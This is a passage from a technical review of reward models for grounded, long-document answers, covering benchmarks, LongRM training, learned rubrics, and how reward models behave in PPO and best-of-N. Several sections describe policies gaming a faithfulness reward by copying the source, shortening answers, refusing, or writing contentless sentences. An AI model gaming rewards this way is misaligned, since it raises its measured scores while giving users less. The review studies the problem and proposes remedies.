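Adding the grounded pairs cut the error rate on grounded answers from 26% to 14%. With 1,500 test pairs, this difference is far too large to be sampling error. The model trained without those pairs had an accuracy of 74%, close to the 74.7% average of the eight existing models.

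The grounded pairs did not visibly harm general judgement. RewardBench rose by 0.7 points, mostly because reasoning went from 90.5% to 92.4%, and that change is within the margin of error. Accuracy on hard chat, where the worse answer is often subtly wrong, rose only from 59.0% to 59.2%. If the new data had made the model better at noticing details in general, we would expect a larger gain there.

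The amount of training data can't explain the mixed model's gain, although that model had 66% more data than the general one and Zhang and colleagues didn't train a control with 33,000 extra general pairs. The model trained only on grounded pairs had a third less data than the general model but scored 11.9 points higher. Skywork trained its older 8B classifier, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, on 80,000 general pairs, and it scored 72.9%.

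Adding the general pairs to the grounded ones raised the model's score on grounded answers only from 85.9% to 86.0%. The general pairs might still reduce the number of grounded pairs a developer needs to collect, but Zhang and colleagues didn't vary that number. The *GRAM* result on summaries suggests that far fewer than 33,000 grounded pairs could be enough.

### What the grounded model may have learned

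The model may have learned to check answers for unsupported claims and omissions, but it could also have raised its score without checking answers against their sources. The training and test pairs come from the same three datasets, the same 12 answer-writing models and the same judge, o3, with the same instructions, and the model could have used any of these similarities.

Twelve models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4, wrote the answers, and o3 preferred some models' answers much more often than others'. If the models' strengths were evenly spaced and the strongest beat the weakest 95% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry formula, always choosing the stronger model's answer would match o3's verdict on 74% of random pairs. The real figure may be higher or lower. A reward model isn't given the writers' names, but it can learn their styles. Anyone with the dataset could measure how well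 the names alone predict o3's verdicts.

The 11,000 examples may also have taught the reward model consistent preferences that o3 has and the journalism graduates don't. The model agreed with o3 on 80.2% of web answers, 92.0% of restaurant descriptions and 85.6% of news summaries, more often than the graduates did on each task. The gap is widest on restaurant descriptions, at nine points, slightly more than sampling error would explain. The graduates may instead have overlooked details in the restaurant data that o3 and the reward model both detected.

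The earlier formula for estimating agreement with people would reduce the 12-point gain to about 7.4 points.

Le and colleagues' models lost at least as much as the full 12 points when moved between some chat datasets. So the result is good evidence that developers should train on data from their own task, but not that the general model lacked a special skill in detecting hallucinations.

Testing the trained model on labels from people would help to settle this. The 2025 paper *Beyond Correctness*, unrelated to Ying and colleagues' writing study of the same name, includes a small test of this kind. Its reward model was trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels to judge whether a search agent's reasoning is faithful to the information it retrieved. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and the reward model's judgements matched the researcher's on 91% of them, a higher rate than for either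 Claude 3.7 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.82, which implies that about 50% agreement would be expected by chance.

This result suggests that a model trained on AI labels needn't lose much agreement with people, at least on a narrow question about faithfulness. It doesn't establish that the student is better than its teacher, because the margin of error is nearly six points and the only annotator was a member of the research team.

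### Extending the context window

OpenGenAlign's reward model accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so it can't score an answer against a long document. The simplest remedy is to extend the input limit of an existing reward model. Tang and colleagues did this in two ways with Con-J, a 7B generative reward model, raising its limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

One was YaRN, which adjusts how a model represents position. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vectors through angles that grow along the text. Texts longer than those used in training produce angles outside the training range. YaRN compresses the positions so that a longer text fits within that range. Extending the length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens requires roughly fourfold compression, but YaRN compresses some rotations less so that the model can still distinguish neighbouring tokens.

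The other method was to fine-tune the model on long inputs. Both methods somewhat improved its judgements on long documents but made it much worse on RewardBench. They also left it with a strong length-related bias at 128,000 tokens.

The fine-tuning data may partly explain this result. According to the paper's appendix, Tang and colleagues padded or truncated examples to the target length. Empty padding gives the model nothing to search through or ignore, and truncation can remove the passage that makes one answer better. The experiment shows that a larger window isn't enough, but it isn't a strong test of long-context training in general.

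### Judging a short text and training on a long one

Tang and colleagues designed their LongRM method to correct the formatting errors and contradictory explanations they had found in generative models' judgements. It has two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning:

1. Weaker models answer questions about long documents, which produces answers of varying quality.
2. A strong model reads only the relevant passages, the question and a reference answer. It then writes an analysis of each answer and a score from 0 to 10.
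3. The researchers restore the other passages, making inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.
4. The reward model learns to write the same analysis and score from the full input.

The judge receives a shortened document because even strong models make mistakes on long inputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in training a language model to answer from long documents. Beam's developers started from structured data, where a database query gives an answer that is certain to be correct. They then wrote the relevant facts into documents and added distracting material. Both methods derive the label from a small amount of text or data before using it with a longer document.

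For LongRM, this works only if the restored passages don't affect the verdict. Suppose a question asks when repairs to the Harwick ferry begin, and the selected passage gives only the date. An answer that also mentions the replacement bus would look partly unsupported, even though the full notice supports it.

Summaries are harder still, because no part of the document is clearly irrelevant. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by marking one passage with tags and asking the reward model to judge a summary of that passage alone. This gives the model practice in finding a passage and comparing a summary with it, but little in deciding whether a summary covers the important points of a whole long document.

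The faithfulness scale also measures something closer to coverage than to faithfulness. The criterion in the instructions is whether the source supports the answer's statements, but most of the levels depend on how many of the key clues the answer uses. An answer that uses them all correctly gets 10, and no level includes a deduction for invented claims.

### Aligning the verdict with the explanation

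In the second stage, several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. The explanation behind the most widely shared score becomes the good output, and explanations behind the least shared scores become bad ones. Training then makes the good output more probable than the bad ones:

loss = −log sigmoid(β(G − B) − γ).

G is the average log probability per token of the good output, and B is the same average for two bad outputs. The preferences here are between judgements, not between the answers the judge reads.

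The loss is low once G exceeds B by clearly more than γ/β. With the main text's values, β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, this threshold is 5, so the good output's tokens would have to be about 148 times (e⁵) as probable on average as the bad output's. The appendix swaps the two values, which lowers the threshold to 0.2, or about 1.2 times as probable, so the appendix is almost certainly right.

This stage used 6,300 examples from the long-context tasks and 80,000 short preference pairs from Skywork-Reward and UltraFeedback. The long examples probably contain most of the tokens, but Tang and colleagues didn't train a model on the short pairs alone, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training in judging responses that the short pairs provide.

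### Gains and costs of LongRM

The table gives pairwise accuracy (%) on Long-RewardBench, averaged over six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and RewardBench scores before and after both stages.

| Model | Long pairs, before | After fine-tuning | After alignment | RewardBench, before | RewardBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J 7B | 30.7 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 84.4 | 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini 8B | 56.5 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 82.1 | 82.4 |
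| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.5 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.4 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Much of the gain could come from the models giving usable verdicts more often. A model that chose at random but always used the right format would score about 50%, so Con-J could have gained 19 of its 28 points without judging any better. Selene-Mini, which was already above 50%, gained only 7.4 points. All four models ended up clearly above chance, so their judgement probably improved too, but by less than the raw gains suggest.

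Tang and colleagues emphasise an overall average that also includes rankings of two to four answers. On this average, the four models gained between 5.0 and 16.2 points and finished between 37.8% and 43.9%. The best two beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 40.9%, but guessing might score about 43%, so this is less impressive than it sounds.

Fine-tuning produced between 58% and 69% of the gain in that average, and alignment produced the rest. Learning from bad outputs as well as good ones seems to help in other grounded tasks too. Working on legal reward models, Franzone and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning was consistently less effective than DPO, which trains on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers.

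The improvement was uneven across lengths. The trained models scored 74–87% at 128,000 tokens but only 52–55% at 8,000 tokens, where Selene-Mini did worse than before training. On summaries, all four improved to between 65% and 69%. On citations, which the training mixture didn't include as a task, they scored between 50% and 56%, and Llama fell from 63% to 50%. There are only 100 citation pairs, so Llama's fall could be due to chance, but these results provide no evidence that the models learned to judge citations.

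Three of the four models kept or improved their RewardBench scores. Qwen3 lost 3.4 points, mainly on hard chat and reasoning. Con-J and Selene-Mini started with higher scores and lost nothing, which counts against Tang and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen3 was vulnerable because its score was already high. Nearly all the reasoning loss came during fine-tuning. Perhaps imitating another model's written analyses disrupted how Qwen3 reasons before it answers.

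### Why classifiers gained less

Tang and colleagues also trained two 8B sequence classifiers on their data, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. GRM-Llama3's overall average rose from 47.6% to 50.5%, and Skywork-Reward-V2's rose from 50.1% to 52.4%. Most of the generative models gained more, which supports the view that much of their improvement came from better formatting.

In the paper's own results, GRM got worse on five of the seven pairwise tasks and Skywork on four, although the paper describes the classifiers' improvement as consistent across all tasks. This table shows three of the seven tasks.

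| Task | GRM, before | GRM, after | Skywork, before | Skywork, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | 55.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 | 74.2 |
| Summaries | 47.5 | 65.0 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| Citations | 60.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |

When the seven tasks are weighted by their number of pairs, GRM's gain is 2.6 points and Skywork's is 0.2. Most of Skywork's improvement on the overall average therefore came from rankings. Of Tang and colleagues' two explanations for the small gains, the more plausible is that classifiers need more long-context data. The other, a lack of room for improvement, can't be the main reason, because GRM started at about 56% on pairs and Skywork at 72%. The training labels may also reward different qualities from the benchmark's metrics. For summaries, the benchmark measures word overlap with a reference, while the training labels come from models that assess accuracy,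 completeness, coherence and concision.

### Training on longer answers

LongRM changes the input length, labels and output format all at once. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing length on its own. They trained reward models on four groups of answers and found that length mattered for generative reward models but hardly at all for classifiers.

The training set began with existing texts. For each one, a model wrote an instruction that the text might answer, a technique called instruction back-translation. New answers were then generated and labelled using the method behind Long-form RewardBench, which produced 30,000 preference pairs. Among the generative models, those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama.

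Huang and colleagues conclude that classifiers generalise better to long answers than generative models do, but input length may increase more for the generative models. In the benchmark's chat section, the chosen answers average 2,286 tokens and the rejected ones 1,719. A classifier takes one answer at a time, while a generative model that picks the best of four takes about 7,400 tokens of answers at once. That may be much longer than any input in its training on short pairs. The results may therefore reflect the effect of scoring answers one at a time as much as the ability to generalise.

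The conclusion is also limited because longer answers may differ in subject or come from stronger models, so the groups may differ in more than length. Another limit is that the training labels follow the same procedure as the test labels. This helps isolate the effect of length, but it means that every group trains the classifier on the benchmark's own preferences. If the chosen answers are usually longer or more detailed in all four groups, a classifier could learn that pattern from any of them.

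### Learning criteria from preferences over research reports

Liu and colleagues found that the most common error among judges of research reports was rewarding qualities outside the rubric. Experts can write a rubric for each question, but doing so for thousands of training questions takes too long. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the rubrics, using people's choices between reports as the training signal.

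The research questions came from a network of linked facts, and AI agents wrote several reports on each. Reports with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations were removed, and the two best remaining reports on each question were kept. Sixteen annotators with at least a master's degree compared the reports. At least three judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label. The dataset has 5,651 pairs in Chinese and English. Two annotators judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

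The rubric generator sees only the question. It writes a list of weighted criteria, about 13 on average, and an LLM judge rates how well each report matches each one. If w is a criterion's weight and v is the rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the report's score is

score = sum of (w × v) / sum of w.

The generator learns by reinforcement learning, writing eight rubrics for each question. Each rubric earns +1 if it gives a higher score to the report that people preferred, and −1 if it doesn't. A language model also awards up to 4 points for the rubric's quality, and a rubric in the wrong format loses a point. The following table gives the share of test pairs on which the preferred report scored higher, using Qwen3-30B except where stated.

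| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8 |
| Scoring each report without a rubric | 54.0 |
| Comparing the two reports without a rubric | 54.5 |
| Prompting for a rubric | 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning on rubrics written by GPT-5 | 59.6 |
| Prompting GPT-5 for a rubric | 60.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, model's opinion of the rubric only | 61.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, human preferences only | 64.8 |
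| Reinforcement learning, both | 65.7 |

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of reinforcement learning. Replacing a model's opinion of the rubric with human preferences raised accuracy by 3.3 points, and by 3.7 when Lv and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14B model. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 574 pairs, which is small enough that neither difference is conclusive on its own, though both favour human preferences. Adding the model's opinion to the human preferences changed the result by only five pairs.

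An accuracy of 65.7% is still modest. Lv and colleagues treat the annotators' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit and conclude that their model comes close to it. But the labels are majority votes, which are more reliable than single votes. Let p be the chance that an annotator picks the more popular report. Then

chance that two annotators agree = p² + (1 − p)²

chance that a majority of three picks the more popular report = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

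If p is the same for every pair, 71.4% agreement means that p is 0.83, and a perfect model would match 92% of the labels. This limit falls to 71.4% only if annotators agree completely on some pairs and are evenly split on all the rest. The true limit is probably between these two figures, so there may be much more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest.

They also didn't train an ordinary sequence classifier on the same preferences, so it isn't clear whether writing out the criteria helps or whether any model trained on these 5,651 pairs would do as well. On the Reddit stories in LitBench, a classifier and a generative model trained on the same data reached the same accuracy.

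### Effects on research agents

Lv and colleagues then used different rubrics to train the same research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its reports on the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. A score of 50 means a report is as good as the reference report.

| Rubrics used to train the agent | Accuracy on human preferences | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (no further training) | – | 41.8 |
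| General, written by people | 48.8 | 42.9 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 60.8 | 43.4 |
| Generator fine-tuned on GPT-5 rubrics | 59.6 | 43.4 |
| Generator trained on human preferences | 65.7 | 49.3 |

Training with the learned rubrics produced a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5's rubrics, although the learned rubrics were only 4.9 points more accurate at predicting human preferences. Accuracy on pairs of good reports seems to predict poorly how much a rubric helps in training. Performance improved slightly even after training with the general rubric, which did no better than guessing on those pairs. This may be because an agent's reports vary more in quality during training than the reports in those pairs.

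DeepResearch Bench may also favour the learned rubrics because it grades much the same qualities that the annotators considered. The annotators judged whether a report met the reader's need and was useful, complete and coherent, and the benchmark grades instruction following, insight, comprehensiveness and readability. Lv and colleagues did not have people compare the trained agents' reports.

Neither the annotators' four criteria nor the benchmark's include a separate check for unsupported claims. The rubrics can penalise errors, but only lightly, because the generator's instructions limit penalties to 1 or 2 points while an essential criterion is worth 5. In one published rubric, for a report on common network failures, the weights add up to 29 after penalties. A report that covers none of the common types of failure loses 5 of the 29 points (17%) on that criterion. One that gives seriously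 misleading technical explanations loses 2 points (7%) through the penalty for errors, though it may also lose marks for clarity. The gains are therefore much better evidence that a model can learn what a report should cover than that it can learn to detect false claims.

### Separating criteria, length, format and labels

These experiments change different parts of the training data, and only some of them change one part at a time.

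| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: adding grounded pairs | source texts, criteria, answer writers and judge | 74.0% to 86.0% |
| Tang and colleagues: LongRM on generative models | labels, input length and output format | gains of 7 to 28 points on long pairs |
| Tang and colleagues: LongRM data on classifiers | labels and input length | gains of 0.2 and 2.6 points on pairs |
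| Huang and colleagues: four length groups | mainly answer length | little change for classifiers, improvement for generative models |
| Lv and colleagues: human preferences instead of a model's opinion | training signal | gains of 3.3 and 3.7 points |

When the training labels already suit the test, length matters least for classifiers. Generative models depend heavily on format, because their judgements are of little use if they can't output them reliably. Human labels help produce better criteria for research reports, though the measured benefit is small.

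The effect of rubrics alone is harder to estimate. Prompting Qwen3-30B for a rubric beat scoring reports without one by 4.5 points. But Lv and colleagues used the much larger Qwen3-235B to apply rubrics during training, and if they also used it in this test, some of the gain may come from the stronger judge. With GPT-5, writing a rubric added only half a point.

The largest gain, on OpenGenAlign, has the least certain cause. Zhang and colleagues could isolate the effect of the criteria by having o3 relabel the same 33,000 pairs for general helpfulness, with no mention of faithfulness or coverage, and training a second model on those labels. If that model also scored about 86% on the original test, familiarity with the texts, the writers and o3's general preferences would be enough to explain the gain. If it stayed near 74%, the criteria would explain most of the gain.

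## What happens when the reward model guides generation

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor guide for training. The benchmark pairs are fixed, but during training the policy's answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it overrates.

### How rare errors become common

Suppose a reward model judges most summaries correctly but gives its highest scores to summaries that state an invented cost. If 1% of a policy's summaries do this, only about 2% of random pairs contain one, so the fault lowers pairwise accuracy by two points at most. In best-of-N selection, though, a summary with an invented cost wins whenever there is one among the N candidates. The chance of that is

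1 − 0.99^N,

which is 15% for 16 candidates and 63% for 100.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by making overrated answers more common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an approximate formula for this under GRPO, which compares the rewards of a group of answers. Let π be the share of answers that show some behaviour, L its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)), and g the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Then

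rate of change of L ≈ 2kgπ(1 − π),

where k is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The product π(1 − π) is about 0.01 when 1% of answers show the behaviour and 0.25 when half do, so the log-odds then grow about 25 times faster. An exploit can therefore stay rare for much of a training run and then spread quickly. Reflection, the company behind Beam, fitted k on a single run and used a related formula to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

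Answers in training are also harder to tell apart than many benchmark pairs, because they all come from one policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* includes a test closer to this situation. One language model answers the same question 32 times, and an automatic check shows which answers are correct. The questions cover maths, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following. The best reward model tested, Athene-RM-70B, scored the correct answer higher in 69% of pairs. An earlier version of Skywork's 27B classifier did so in 56% of pairs, and its successor scores 94% on RewardBench.

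The same study measured the quality of the selected answer as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On code, many reward models picked worse answers from large groups than from smaller ones, a problem known as over-optimisation. Some of these reward models favoured the correct program in fewer than half of the pairs, so more candidates gave them more chances to pick a wrong one.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

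The most direct test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and see how good the policy becomes, but this costs far more than running a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* ran this test on a selection of reward models, and visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena voted on the resulting policies' answers. This experiment produced the negative relation with RewardBench scores described earlier.

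Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted the results of best-of-16 selection well, but that for PPO the scores only separated poor reward models from decent ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced PPO policies of about the same quality, averaged over nine general tasks.

The score reported for each reward model comes from the best checkpoint across training runs with various settings. This is reasonable if a developer can also find the best checkpoint, but it hides over-optimisation, because a policy that improved and then collapsed would get the same score as one that reached the same quality and kept it. Developers training a policy to write long reports may not have a test reliable enough to tell them when to stop.

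Best-of-N results are easier to predict than PPO results because the policy doesn't change, so the reward model only has to rank the kind of answers the policy already writes. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher benchmark scores selected better answers from a 13B policy on maths and code. PPO results also depend on how well the reward model matches the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different base model from the policy's, or trained on different prompts, did worse in PPO than their best-of-N results would suggest.

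### PPO with a grounded reward model

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on grounded answers. They trained two policies with PPO, once with the reward model they had trained on grounded pairs and once with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the best general reward model on their benchmark. The table shows how often (%) each policy's answer after training beat its answer before training. o3 judged the first four columns, and the grounded reward model judged the last.

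| Policy and reward model | Web answers | Restaurants | News summaries | Average | Average by grounded reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, grounded | 85.2 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| 8B, general | 66.6 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| 3B, grounded | 72.4 | 91.0 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 88.4 |
| 3B, general | 62.6 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 71.6 | 77.3 |

The grounded reward model gave better results on every task and with both policies. Its average lead was 15.8 points with the 8B policy and 9.5 with the 3B one, compared with 7.8 points in pairwise accuracy. Unlike in Malik and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two good reward models carried over to PPO. One reason may be that the grounded model was trained on the same kinds of prompt as the policies. The choice of base model can't be the reason, since both reward models and both policies belong to the Llama 3 family. The general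 reward model also helped, and its policies beat their starting points about 72% of the time.

However, o3 had also labelled the grounded reward model's training data, so the test partly measures how well the policies learned o3's preferences. If o3's disagreements with people were independent of which policy wrote the answer, the formula from the section on benchmarks would lower the 8B policies' win rates from 87.7% and 71.9% to about 73% and 64%, and the lead would shrink from 15.8 points to 9.8. But that assumption is less plausible here than on a fixed benchmark, because training pushes the policy towards answers that o3 overrates.

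The last column shows no clear sign that the policies trained with the grounded reward model learned to exploit faults peculiar to it. If they had, that model would rate them much more highly than o3 does. It did rate them higher, by 2.8 points for the 8B policy and 7.3 for the 3B one, but it also rated the policies trained with the general reward model higher than o3 did, by 6.4 and 5.7 points. This comparison wouldn't reveal faults that the reward model shares with o3. Having people compare the two trained policies' answers directly would be a better test.

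Zhang and colleagues also used the grounded reward model to pick the best of four answers on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require combining facts from several documents. The reward model was not trained on either. The table gives the scores, and its last column shows results for a single answer from the policies trained by PPO.

| Policy and test | One answer | Best of four | One answer after PPO |
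|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, HotpotQA | 28.5 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
| 3B, MuSiQue | 8.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| 8B, HotpotQA | 38.3 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 8B, MuSiQue | 14.6 | 24.9 | 26.4 |

Selecting among four answers raised scores by 6 to 11 points, and PPO raised them about as much without generating four each time. The reward model is clearly useful beyond its own three tasks. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a general reward model, so the results don't show whether the grounded training data caused the gains. Simply choosing the most common of the four answers might also have raised scores. The correct answers are short facts, so the test doesn't measure coverage or unsupported claims in longer text.

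### Choosing training examples for long documents

A reward model can also choose the answers used to fine-tune a policy. Tang and colleagues tested LongRM this way, using 4,000 prompts from a dataset of questions about documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt and was then fine-tuned on the one the reward model scored higher. They did this with a reward model before and after its long-context training, and tested the resulting policies on LongBench, a set of long-input tasks.

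| Answers used for fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.97 | 37.81 |
| Chosen by the short-context reward model | 34.56 | 37.54 |
| Chosen by LongRM | 35.90 | 38.01 |

The short-context reward models' choices made both policies slightly worse. LongRM's choices improved Llama by only 0.9 points and Qwen3 by 0.2, though Tang and colleagues call the improvement significant. Most of Llama's gain came from synthetic tasks and questions about single documents. Llama scored 9.26 with LongRM and 9.27 with the short-context reward model on summaries, the task that depends most on comprehensiveness.

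A useful control would have been to pick one of the two answers at random. Con-J, the short-context reward model used with Llama, often fails to give a usable verdict beyond its 32,000-token limit, so its choices may have been close to random. If so, the experiment shows that LongRM chooses better than chance, but not that ordinary reward models mislead a policy on long documents.

Learning from the policy's own answers had one clear advantage over learning from the answers supplied with the dataset. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on the supplied answers, its performance fell as training continued.

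### A faithfulness reward that encourages copying

One way to try to reduce hallucination is to reward a policy for the share of its sentences that the source supports. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that policies trained this way learn to copy the source, write less or write sentences with almost no content.

Their reward comes from a fact checker, a 7B model that estimates the probability that the supplied passages support a sentence. A sentence counts as supported at 0.5 or above. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Let a be the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, c the same share for copied sentences, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward for an answer is then

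R = a + ρ(c − a).

If copied sentences are supported more often than the model's own, copying more raises the reward. In a set of human-checked answers, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of the others. At these rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 25% to 75% would raise the reward from 90.4% to 95.5% without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

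Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers. The table shows the results. "Empty" is the share of the model's supported sentences that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The second column of figures gives the share of expected facts that appear in the answers. All figures except word counts are percentages.

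| Training | Reward | Expected facts | Words per answer | Text copied | Refusals | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

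Every method raised the reward but made answers omit more of the expected facts. Ordinary GRPO shortened answers to about 14 words, mostly copied. Llama 3.1 8B exploited the reward differently, by filling its answers with sentences such as "A film was made." Its answers earned a reward of 99.8% but contained 0.5% of the expected facts.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting point prevented extra copying here, but refusals more than doubled. In theory, the best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

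(starting probability) × e^(R/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Pham and colleagues used β = 0.04, so an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 12 times (e^2.5) as likely relative to the other. A larger β would weaken this effect, but it would weaken it equally for answers that earn their reward by better grounding. Penalising copying directly did reduce it, but the policy then refused to answer most questions.

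Best-of-N selection has the same bias towards copied text, even though it doesn't train the generating model. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-reward answer out of eight, it contained more copied text than the average answer for every model and dataset they tried.

### Crediting only the model's own sentences

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, the number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy writes two three-sentence answers about the Harwick ferry notice. The notice supports all three sentences in the first answer, which gets a reward of 1, but only two in the second, which gets 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so every sentence in the first answer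 gets an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second gets −1, including the two that the notice supports.

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it isn't copied, isn't empty and has support in the passages. ASC then compares it with all the other sentences in the group, whichever answer they come from. If each sentence earns either 0 or 1, four of the six sentences here earn 1, so the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47.

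| Answer | Sentence | Type | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Harwick ferry will stop running on 3 March for repairs to its hull. | copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| 1 | A bus runs in its place from Monday to Friday. | own, supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| 1 | Nothing runs on Saturdays or Sundays. | own, supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| 2 | Hull repairs will close the ferry from 3 March. | own, supported | −1 | +0.71 |
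| 2 | The work should take about six weeks. | own, supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| 2 | The repairs will cost £2 million. | own, unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO encourages the copied sentence, and it discourages two accurate sentences because they are in the same answer as an invented cost. Under the ordinary reward, the policy could also raise the second answer's score to 1 just by deleting its last sentence. ASC discourages only the copied sentence and the invented cost.

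In practice the credit is graded. If p is the checker's probability that the passages support a sentence, the credit is 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 when p is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. A sentence with p = 0.6 earns 0.26 and one with p = 0.9 earns 0.85, which encourages sentences with a high probability of support.

Pham and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, three of which they had not used in training. In all 20 combinations, ASC lowered the share of the model's own sentences that were unsupported, by a median of 38%. The other methods lowered it by 31–36%, but usually by making the model copy more, refuse more or write less. ASC also increased the number of supported sentences in the model's own words by a median of 46%.

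The next table gives averages over the 20 combinations, in percentages. "Sentence reward" scores sentences separately but allows copying and empty sentences. Coverage is the share of a reference answer's key points that the policy's answer conveys, measured on the three datasets that have reference answers. The last column gives the policy's win rate against the untrained model, as judged by an LLM, with ties counted as half a win.

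| Training | Reward | Coverage | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO with a penalty for drift | 92.7 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 90.2 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| ASC | 90.6 | 46.8 | 51.0 |

The policy with the highest reward covered less than the untrained model, direct evidence that raising a faithfulness score can make answers less comprehensive. ASC avoided this, but it raised coverage by only 1.8 points, and the judge rated its answers about as good overall as the untrained model's. Its main benefit is that it makes answers more reliable without losing content.

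Human annotators found a smaller improvement than the automatic judge did. On one dataset, they marked 24.8% of sentences from the ASC-trained Llama 8B as unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. That is a fall of about 25%, whereas the automatic judge measured a 38% fall for the same model and dataset. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, annotators preferred the ASC-trained model 22 times and the untrained model 12 times, too small a difference to be conclusive.

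ASC doesn't reward refusals, so when the passages didn't contain the answer, the trained policies tried to answer most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. On 181 such questions, the judge preferred the refusals overall, and ASC won only 32% of the comparisons. General reward models already tend to favour answering over refusing, so a developer using ASC would need a separate reward for justified refusals. The copying test detects only matching words, so a policy could learn to paraphrase the source closely instead. However, ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations.

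Reward models trained on preferences could also favour copying, since a copied sentence is easy to judge as faithful. Measuring how much Zhang and colleagues' PPO policies copy from their sources would show whether some of their improvement came from copying.

### Separate checks for claims and coverage

A faithfulness score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so developers often combine several checks. LongReward (2024) was an early example for long documents. It has a language model grade each answer on helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness, then uses the average grade to build preference pairs for DPO. To grade faithfulness, the model checks whether the document supports each statement in the answer. To grade completeness, it collects the information relevant to the question from each segment of the document, then checks whether the answer includes it. This completeness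 check resembles the approach that worked best on omissions from medical notes.

However, averaging lets high grades offset a low one. An answer with three grades of 10 and a 2 for completeness gets the same reward as one with four grades of 8. If a policy can raise the other grades more easily, training on the average does little to make it cover more of the document.

LongRLVR and LongR instead add a reward for identifying or consulting the useful passages in a document. When only a few passages in a long document are relevant, a reward for the final answer alone gives the policy little information about which ones to use. The added reward helps with comprehensiveness to the extent that the policy has to find all the relevant evidence. But a policy can find a passage and still leave its content out of a report, so rewarding it for finding evidence doesn't fully replace checking the report's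 coverage.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used two judges on requests for long answers about one or more documents. One judge checks that the supplied text supports every claim. The other checks that the answer addresses every part of the request, using a reference answer as a guide. The second judge should stop a policy from earning the reward with a few safe sentences. It is probably best at catching omissions when the request lists what to include, as in "Compare the costs, risks and benefits". When the request is only "summarise these documents", the check depends on how complete the reference answer is.

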